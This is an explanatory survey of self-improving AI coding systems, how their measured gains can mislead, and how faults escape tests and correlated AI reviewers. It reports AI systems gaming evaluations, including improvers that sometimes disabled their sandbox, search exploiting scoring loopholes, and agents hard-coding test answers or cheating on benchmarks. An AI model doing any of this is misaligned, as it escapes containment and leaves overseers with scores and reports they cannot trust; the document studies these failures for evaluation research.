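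A foundation model is trained on a great deal of working code, so the code it proposes usually runs and often addresses the problem. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, tested whether such a model could improve an "improver", a program that improves other programs. The first improver took a program and a scoring function, prompted the model for several better versions and returned the one with the highest score. STOP then ran the improver on its own source code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs.

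The average quality of STOP's improvers rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The selection procedure was the same, so the difference probably came from the quality of the models' proposals. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used established search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse results early on to avoid getting stuck. In well under 1% of cases, its code also switched off the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. STOP never changed the model's weights, so it improved only part of the system.

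AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, applied the same idea on a larger scale. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numerical scores. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and gives them, with their scores, to Gemini models, which propose edits. It then runs the evaluator on the new programs and saves the promising ones in the database for later rounds.

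AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. A scheduling rule it wrote recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google chose this rule over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a small case of a system speeding up the production of its own successors.

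Selection remained necessary even with better proposals. AlphaEvolve did worse on the two comparison problems when the models started from the same program each time instead of building on earlier results. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise made almost no progress without its archive. AlphaEvolve also did worse when the models' instructions lacked background information.

Later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that it readily exploited loopholes in their scoring programs, such as errors from numerical approximation. They had to write stricter scoring programs to get real solutions. The matrix result was less vulnerable to this problem, because anyone can multiply out the 48 products and check that they give the right answer for every pair of matrices.

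*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), also updates the model's weights during the search by training it on its own attempts at the problem. With an open-weight model and a few hundred dollars per problem, this approach beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how little two sets of numbers can overlap. The model's proposals improve as the search goes on, which Friedberg had wanted from his Learner.

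### How many trials a useful change takes

If each change has the same independent chance p of being useful, the expected number of trials until the first useful change is 1/p, and the chance of finding at least one in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a million blind changes is useful, compared with one in fifty of the changes a foundation model proposes. Finding the first useful change would then take an average of a million trials with blind changes and fifty with the model's.

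| | Blind changes | Guided changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a change is useful | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected trials per useful change | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Trials for a 90% chance of at least one | about 2,300,000 | 114 |
| Useless changes accepted per useful one, if the test wrongly passes 1% | about 10,000 | about 0.5 |

Guided search needs 20,000 times fewer trials than blind search, so it is faster overall even if each trial takes 1,000 times as long. If a blind trial took one second and a guided trial took 1,000 seconds, finding one useful change would take about 12 days with blind search and about 14 hours with guided search.

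The table's last row matters more for control. In that row, the test is assumed to accept every useful change and 1% of useless ones. Useful changes would then make up about one in 10,000 of those accepted under blind search, and about two-thirds under guided search. With better proposals, a change that passes the same imperfect test is therefore far more likely to be useful, provided that the useless changes are no better at passing it. That condition is less certain to hold for a foundation model, because its mistakes are often plausible.

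A model's proposals are not independent of one another. If it misinterprets a problem, it may make the same error on its fiftieth attempt as on its first, and more trials will help little. It may also never propose an unfamiliar change that a random search would eventually find. Some randomness is therefore still useful in guided search, for example in choosing which earlier variant to build on.

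Informed proposals, graded feedback and quick trials can partly make up for one another. Largely blind edits made Bowtie2 much faster because each variant was quick to test and the scores were informative. A strong model can manage with fewer trials and coarser scores. But none of these can replace a reliable evaluator. If the score rewards the wrong thing, better proposals and more trials both make the search more likely to find something like H59.

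## Are the measured gains real?

Researchers usually judge a self-modifying system by the score of its best variant. That variant can outscore its ancestors because it is a better system, because it was lucky, because it adapted to the particular tasks in the test, or because it is reward hacking. Only the first is a real improvement. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but further measurements can.

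| Reason for the higher score | Same tasks, run again | New tasks, same kind of tests | Same tasks, stricter hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| Luck | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Fitting to the test tasks | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain mostly stays |
| Reward hacking | Gain stays | Gain may stay | Gain disappears |

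### The luck in picking the best

Suppose a system makes 80 variants and none of the changes matters, so every variant truly solves 20% of tasks. Each variant attempts 60 tasks. Its score will vary around 20% with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/60), or about 5 percentage points. If the system picks the highest scorer among N equally good variants, that variant's expected score is about

p + κ × √(p(1 − p)/n)

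Here p is the true success rate, n is the number of tasks, and κ is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. κ is about 1.0 for 4 variants, 1.8 for 16 and 2.4 for 80. The best of the 80 variants will therefore score about 33%, an apparent gain of 13 points even though nothing has improved. Real agents' scores vary less than this, so their gain from luck would be somewhat smaller.

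The Darwin Gödel Machine also made 80 variants from an agent that solved 20% of its tasks, but its best variant solved 50.0% of 200 tasks. Luck cannot explain most of that gain, because a variant with a true rate of 20% would solve about 40 of the 200 tasks, and 100 is more than ten standard errors above that. Early luck also has less effect on the larger test. If the same variant solved 20 of the first 60 tasks by luck, it would solve about 28 of the next 140, for a total of 24%.

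Luck could explain the last few points of the measured gain. If five variants all had a true solve rate of 46%, the best of them would score about 50% on 200 tasks by chance. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues found that their best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7% of the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set. Luck and fitting to the 50 tasks could both have contributed to the drop.

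Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If s is the spread in the candidates' true quality and e is the noise in each candidate's score, the real share is

s²/(s² + e²)

If the variants' true scores have a spread of 5 points and the measurement noise is also 5 points, half of the measured lead is real. If the spread falls to 1 point and the noise stays the same, only about 4% is. A system that has already made its easy improvements may therefore be choosing variants mostly by luck, unless it tests them on more tasks.

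Hu and Tang measured the effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also tested the results on 600 held-out questions. By the end of a run, the score used for selection was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

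The models improved, but mostly at the start. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, while only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. When a newer model started from an already good instruction and selected rewrites using 16 questions, its selection scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang also found inflated gains in GEPA, a program that optimises prompts. On one task with 16 selection questions, its own score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

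*PACE* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting changes, a statistical test that compares a new version with the current one question by question and adjusts the number of comparisons to the strength of the evidence. Hu and Tang tried three other strict rules over whole runs, and none beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Strict rules reject useful changes along with useless ones. On a task that involved sorting questions by type, one standard test lost 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. The simple rule may also be stricter than it looks, because a version accepted by luck keeps its inflated score, which every later version has to beat.

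Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the system had never used worked better as a check on the final result. It removed the average bias and cost a tenth as much as the search, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, whose results vary more from run to run. Their model predicts a larger winner's curse for these agents if the changes are otherwise similar.

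The order of the tasks can also affect the measured gains. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers agents that save written notes as they work through a series of tasks. When the tasks were shuffled, the agents' performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. One run in one order is therefore weak evidence that such an agent has improved.

### What a system appears to gain when nothing changes

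The most direct way to measure noise is to put an unchanged system through the same evaluation. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B, a small model that trained itself in three rounds on its own answers to mathematics problems, with an untrained copy evaluated in the same way. Any apparent change in the copy must be noise, and the size of that change gives a baseline, or null, for judging the trained model.

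One common measure gives a model 128 attempts at each problem before training and another 128 afterwards, then counts the problems it never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, an untrained copy of the model "learned" 7 of 25 competition problems, or 28%. Three runs of one self-training method scored between 17% and 36%, which is within the range for untrained copies.

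Probability explains this. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts about 53% of the time. Given another 128 attempts, it will succeed at least once about 47% of the time, even though its ability has not changed.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared 110 pairs of evaluations of the untrained model, about 6% of unreached problems still counted as learned under this stricter measure. They got a reliable test only by pooling eleven evaluations, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and checking whether the trained model's success rate on each problem was higher than chance would explain. This test gave no false alarms on the untrained model.

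In the test, self-training improved the model's results on at most 2 of the 22 problems it had rarely or never solved. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of them, so the test could detect real gains. On the 10 problems the model had never solved, the difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant.

Self-training also did damage that was not visible in the average score. Xu and colleagues tracked 1,163 problems that were neither easy nor hopeless for the model. The model lost 106 problems under one form of self-training and 88 under another, all of which it had previously solved more often than not. An untrained copy lost about 8. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses, so selecting versions by their average would have kept that one. These results come from one small model trained for a short period,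 and longer training might achieve more.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

A system can also score higher because it uses more compute. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose among them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewriting a harness achieves more than using the same budget for extra attempts.

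The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method started from a harness with a single tool for running commands and was limited to five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement gives each attempt a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution runs all the tasks, rewrites the harness and repeats, producing a single harness for all tasks. Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

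The table gives average percentages of tasks solved across the three models and two runs.

| Method | Without test cases | With test cases, first-attempt score | With test cases, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt with the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
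| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without test cases, the model had to judge its own work, and harness evolution did slightly worse overall than leaving the harness unchanged. Only GPT-5.4 got worse, falling from 75.3 to 69.7, while the other two models gained a little. Parallel sampling helped all three models.

With test cases, the gap between 82.0 and 69.7 makes harness evolution look worse than it was. Parallel sampling's "first-attempt" score is for an answer that the tests had already picked out of five, while harness evolution's is for a single attempt with the finished harness. When both get five attempts, parallel sampling scores 82.0 and harness evolution 79.0, a difference of less than three tasks. A better harness would also keep its advantage on later tasks without extra computation, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts and a reliable test for each task.

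That advantage depends on the harness working on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 was unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test with 34 tasks could miss a real gain of a few points, but it would probably have shown a large one.

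Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command tool and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. They found much larger gains in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score compares the player's efficiency with a human's. With equal budgets, an agent that could rewrite its harness scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for sequential refinement. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1, so both gains were about 80%. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was 11%.

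The agents wrote themselves useful tools, including one that compares successive frames of a game. In one game, such changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. These games give detailed feedback and differ greatly from the models' prior knowledge, so the agents have a lot to learn during play. But Wang and colleagues scored each harness on the same game it had adapted to, so the results show that rewriting a harness can be a good way to solve a hard problem, not that the new harness will help with the next one.

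### How far gains carry over

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer step by step in six games. They compared three systems: ACE, which keeps a book of written advice; AHE, the harness-rewriting method that Wang and colleagues used; and HyperAgents, whose improver can rewrite both the agent and itself. Each system improved itself on each game separately, which gave 18 cases.

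| Test after self-improvement | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks, played again | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| A different game with the same main skill | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The systems improved on new tasks of the same difficulty, which fitting to the practice tasks cannot explain. Some of these gains were large, with HyperAgents rising from 0.597 to 1.433 in a combat game. Results were less reliable on tasks further from the practice tasks, and in different games the three systems got worse almost as often as they got better. All three improved at a minesweeper-like game after practising on a game about a hero's quest, but got slightly worse at the quest game after practising on the minesweeper-like one. Xu and Yang's team also tested HyperAgents on games with a different main skill,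 and it improved in five of eight cases.

The losses on earlier tasks are harder to interpret. Some may be noise, but they are also consistent with later changes damaging earlier abilities, as in Xu and Yan's mathematics experiment.

Varied practice produced more general gains in the combat game. HyperAgents reached 1.433 on new tasks after practising on random tasks, compared with 0.772 after practising on a single task of the same difficulty. A developer can therefore limit fitting to the practice tasks by changing them during the search.

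The agents became better players in the main experiments, but none of the 915 changes that the systems kept altered the improvement procedure, even though HyperAgents was free to alter its own. About 88% of the changes affected prompts and memory, and the rest affected the harness. Variants of HyperAgents with explicit permission to rewrite the improvement procedure did so, and one scored 1.326 in the combat game, compared with 1.207 for the same design with a fixed procedure. *SelfImprove-Bench* reports this comparison for only one game.

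### Gains on visible tests only

New tasks do not expose reward hacking if their tests have the same weakness as the old tests. To find reward hacking, researchers need hidden tests that better match what people want.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested three leading models in thousands of runs. The agents repeatedly revised programs and could see their scores on a public evaluation, the proxy, but not on a more realistic hidden one. In runs on kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips, 73.8% of optimisations improved the proxy score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the figure was 46.8%.

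Longer searches increased the share of reward hacking from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers also had agents criticise their own work, at random moments or after a suspicious jump in the score. This reduced hacking on kernels by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes increased hacking.

These figures count every proxy gain that did not carry over, so they probably include lucky scores and solutions that overfitted the public evaluation. They are better evidence that visible gains mislead than of how often agents exploit loopholes. The agents were revising other programs, not their own harnesses, but a self-modifying system that selects on visible scores faces the same problem.

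*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each required feature individually, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test used both in one query. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed far more of the hidden ones.

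The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 points larger for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated them, and further search did not reliably help. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs, which is plainly reward hacking. Other failures came from features that worked alone but did not share information properly. Zhao and colleagues also count these failures as reward hacking, but many are ordinary faults that the visible tests missed.

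### The defenders' reply

Supporters of trial and selection reply that luck and overfitting cannot explain gains that carry over to tasks and models outside the search. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored twice as high as the initial agent on Polyglot. It also did far better than the initial agent when both used a newer foundation model. These results are good evidence against the claim that the whole gain was noise.

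Results on new benchmarks are a weaker answer to the point about extra attempts, because the agent also tries several times on each new benchmark. In the extreme case, an agent with a 20% chance on every task would solve 49% of them (1 − 0.8³) if it made three independent attempts and always recognised a correct one. The real effect is probably much smaller. When Wang and colleagues had models choose among five of their own attempts without test cases, the average score rose by only about 4 points.

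Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) answered more of the objections in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their company, Weco AI, built AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system selects variants by hidden scores from separate data. Every variant also has the same spending limit on each task, so none can win by using more computing.

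In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept 7, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-built agent, developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final evolved agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in selection. One of these involved the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the search. Two evolved agents each worked on it three times, and all six runs arrived at the same family of changes with nearly identical gains, which would not happen by luck.

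Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which the search had not used. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for an evolved one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Selecting on hidden scores may partly explain the drop, since exploiting only the visible tests does not raise a variant's hidden score.

The evidence for continuing improvement is weaker. The variant kept at step 47 beat the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, so the later changes did not help everywhere. Two more searches found improvements, but one kept only two rewrites and the other kept four. When an evolved agent took over proposing rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues could not tell whether it did that job better than the human-built agent.

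AIDE² may also help explain the flat result on Terminal-Bench. It kept about one rewrite in 14. At that rate, a search with a budget of five, which allows four rewrites, would have about a one in four chance of finding any improvement. AIDE² found its first two improvements within six steps, so early rewrites may succeed more often, but five rounds is still a short search. Wang and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the way researchers had been reporting gains, but weaker evidence against harness evolution itself.

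### An experiment that would decide the matter

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to the necessary experiment with agents that write programs for robots. The agents save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. The researchers compared one long session with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. They also compared agents with and without a library. They repeated most runs three times, and a separate program graded the results from starting positions the agents had never seen.

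Long sessions did better than several short attempts when a short session would have ended before the agent's first success. Otherwise, the two did about equally well. The library added an average of 12.0 points where a model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, but only 3.0 points below that range and 0.9 above it. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that another model had written. What an agent retains can therefore help much more than extra attempts, but it can also lower the score.

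A similar experiment with self-modifying coding agents would compare the full system with three alternatives that start from the same agent and foundation model.

| Alternative | What a tie with the full system would mean |
|---|---|
| The first agent makes more attempts at each task | The gain came from extra computing |
| The system keeps working variants by lottery instead of by score | Selection added nothing to the model's proposals |
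| The first agent makes every change | The system did not become better at changing itself |

Researchers would select variants on one set of tasks and measure them once on a second set. The second set should include harder and unfamiliar tasks. People who had not seen the variants would write stricter hidden tests. Researchers would also evaluate the unchanged first agent repeatedly to measure the noise in the scores.

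If two agents get different results on 20% of tasks and one is truly 5 percentage points better, researchers would need about 620 tasks in the final test for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would also need to run several complete searches for each version, because the result of any one search could be due to luck. Five searches for each of the three self-modifying versions would cost about $330,000, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $22,000 per search. The final tests would add roughly $75,000 at $6 a task, plus the cost of the extra attempts.

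The comparison with extra attempts should also include the cost of the search. At $6 per attempt, five attempts cost $24 more than one. An evolved agent that needed one attempt to match the first agent's results with five would repay a $22,000 search after about 920 tasks. Even a modest gain could be worth the cost for a harness that developers use every day, provided that the gain carries over from the benchmark to their tasks.

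## How many faults in AI-written code escape tests and reviewers?

A variant can improve on its parent and still contain faults that its tests missed. Researchers estimate how common such faults are by re-examining code that has already passed its checks, using extra tests, simulated attacks or careful human review.

### Random repairs that passed their tests

GenProg, a program that predates foundation models, repaired bugs through random edits and selection. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that for 37 of those 55, none of GenProg's patches gave correct outputs even on the tests meant to validate them. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it had finished without signalling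 an error. For the other 18 defects, at least one patch passed every test, but GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of them. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, did little better.

| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

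For comparison, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It matched the other tools because 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were equivalent to a single removal of functionality. Removing a feature that crashes stops the crash, and the patch passes as long as no other test needs the feature. Some of these patches created new security holes by deleting safety checks. When the researchers added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg, it found no patches.

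GenProg's edits may also have been too limited. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) notes that later systems found correct patches for some of these defects, but that GenProg could never have generated those patches. In such cases, GenProg probably generated only wrong patches and kept the ones that passed the tests.

### Patches from foundation models

Foundation models propose much better patches, but some that pass the tests are still wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they originally fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

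They then had a model write new tests to look for differences in behavior between each patch and the human repair, and the tests found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so they checked 77 of the patches that differed by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. They estimate from these results that about 11% of the patches that the benchmark counts as correct are wrong.

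In one case, a mathematics program wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human repair corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The patch stopped the error but also let the program accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests did not catch this faulty patch, which is the same kind of repair that GenProg used to make.

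METR (2026) compared test results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

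Half is not a fault rate, however, because maintainers could reject a patch for poor style as well as for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI points out that tests written for one repair can also reject other valid ones, although METR found only one such case among 27 issues it checked.

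### Working code that is insecure

Ordinary tests are especially poor at finding security faults because they check that a program does what it should, not that it does nothing else. Suppose an agent writes itself a tool meant to open files only in the agent's own folder. The tool may pass every test but still open files elsewhere on the computer when a file name contains "../", which means "go up one folder".

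In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) screened patches that four models had written for SWE-bench tasks, including only those that fixed the reported bug and passed the project's full test suite. The share of these patches with a security weakness ranged from 4.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 6.0% for Qwen3-Coder, although nobody had tried to trick the models.

The rate is far higher on tasks where security is difficult. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real projects. Human programmers had introduced a security fault when they wrote each of these features. The request describes only the feature, and separate hidden tests check whether the new code has the fault. The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. The table takes the Claude 4 Sonnet results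 from the original paper, the GPT-5.5 results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (April 2026), and the Fable 5.1 results from a later Endor Labs report (September 2026).

| Model | Solution works | Solution works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

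Working code from newer models is less likely to be insecure, but newer models also write working code more often. The share of all tasks that ended with a working but insecure solution was 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Fable 5.1, so a person who relied on ordinary tests would have accepted about as many insecure features from the newest model as from the oldest. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different harnesses, and Endor Labs had to correct some scores after finding scoring errors and agents that had cheated.

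Other evidence shows less progress. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56% on its security tasks across more than 100 models and four years, with no improvement over that period. That average includes many weaker models. GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven models Veracode added in 2026, passed 68% of the tasks.

Existing code strongly affects how secure new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each agent had to fill in missing code where a memory error was possible. The researchers prepared two copies of every project, one in which similar code elsewhere handled memory safely and one in which it did not.

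With unsafe code nearby, the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code only partly reduced the effect. When asked to explain an insecure choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. The solutions only had to compile and withstand one known attack, so they were tested less than most real code would be. Even so, an agent that edits its own harness always works near code it wrote earlier.

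### Why similar reviewers miss the same faults

Developers add reviewers to catch what tests miss. Two reviewers help much more if they make different mistakes, but an experiment from the 1980s gave a reason to doubt that they do. At the time, some engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

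In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals come from a threatening missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed together.

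Programs written without any contact between their authors can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and any two programs both fail on 0.25%. That is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if each program's failures were spread evenly over all inputs.

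In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening test. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

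Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages, although none of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

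Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused over half of all the failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of the possible gain.

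Models share errors when they judge answers as well as when they write programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so reviewers' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

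Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false statement at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the judgements. Each model's own error rate mattered at least as much as how different the two models were.

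### A worked example

Suppose an agent's code contains 1,000 faults. Tests catch 80% of them, leaving 200, and a reviewer catches 75% of those, leaving 50. A second reviewer who also catches 75% and errs independently would leave 12.5 faults on average, or 1.25% of the original total. But if the second reviewer misses every fault the first one missed, all 50 remain, or 5%.

The formula also covers the cases between these two. If each reviewer misses a quarter of the faults, the share that both miss is 0.0625 + 0.1875ρ.

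| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Share of reviewed faults that both miss | Faults that escape, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 11.1% | 22 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 13.0% | 26 |
| 1 (identical) | 25% | 50 |

The two middle correlations come from judgements of simple statements, so real code reviews may differ. The table also assumes that reviewers spot faults that escape the tests as easily as any others. That is probably optimistic, because reviewers and whoever wrote the tests often work from the same incomplete description. If each reviewer caught only half of the faults that got past the tests, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, then 68 faults would escape. A developer could therefore catch more faults by improving one reviewer than by adding a second with the same weaknesses.

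A small experiment gives some support for using different models to review AI-written work. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths undetected. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two models. A cheaper model from another developer reviewed the work no better than Opus 4.6 did.

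### How much people still check

People are the most obvious source of different mistakes, but Sun and colleagues note that developers review a falling share of the code that agents write. They cite a report from Google that agents write 75% of its new code, a share close to Anthropic's, and a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents every day at work.

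According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure does not measure how closely anyone read the code, because a person can steer a change by setting the goal, rejecting a first attempt and accepting the second, perhaps without reading any of it. The other 12% or so apparently went through without even that much involvement.

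In a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, which the software company SmartBear published in 2006, reviewers usually found fewer defects per line when they read more than about 450 lines an hour. Someone who reviews 400 lines an hour for four hours a day can cover 1,600 lines a day. If ten agents each wrote 2,000 lines a day, reviewing all of it at that rate would take twelve or thirteen people.

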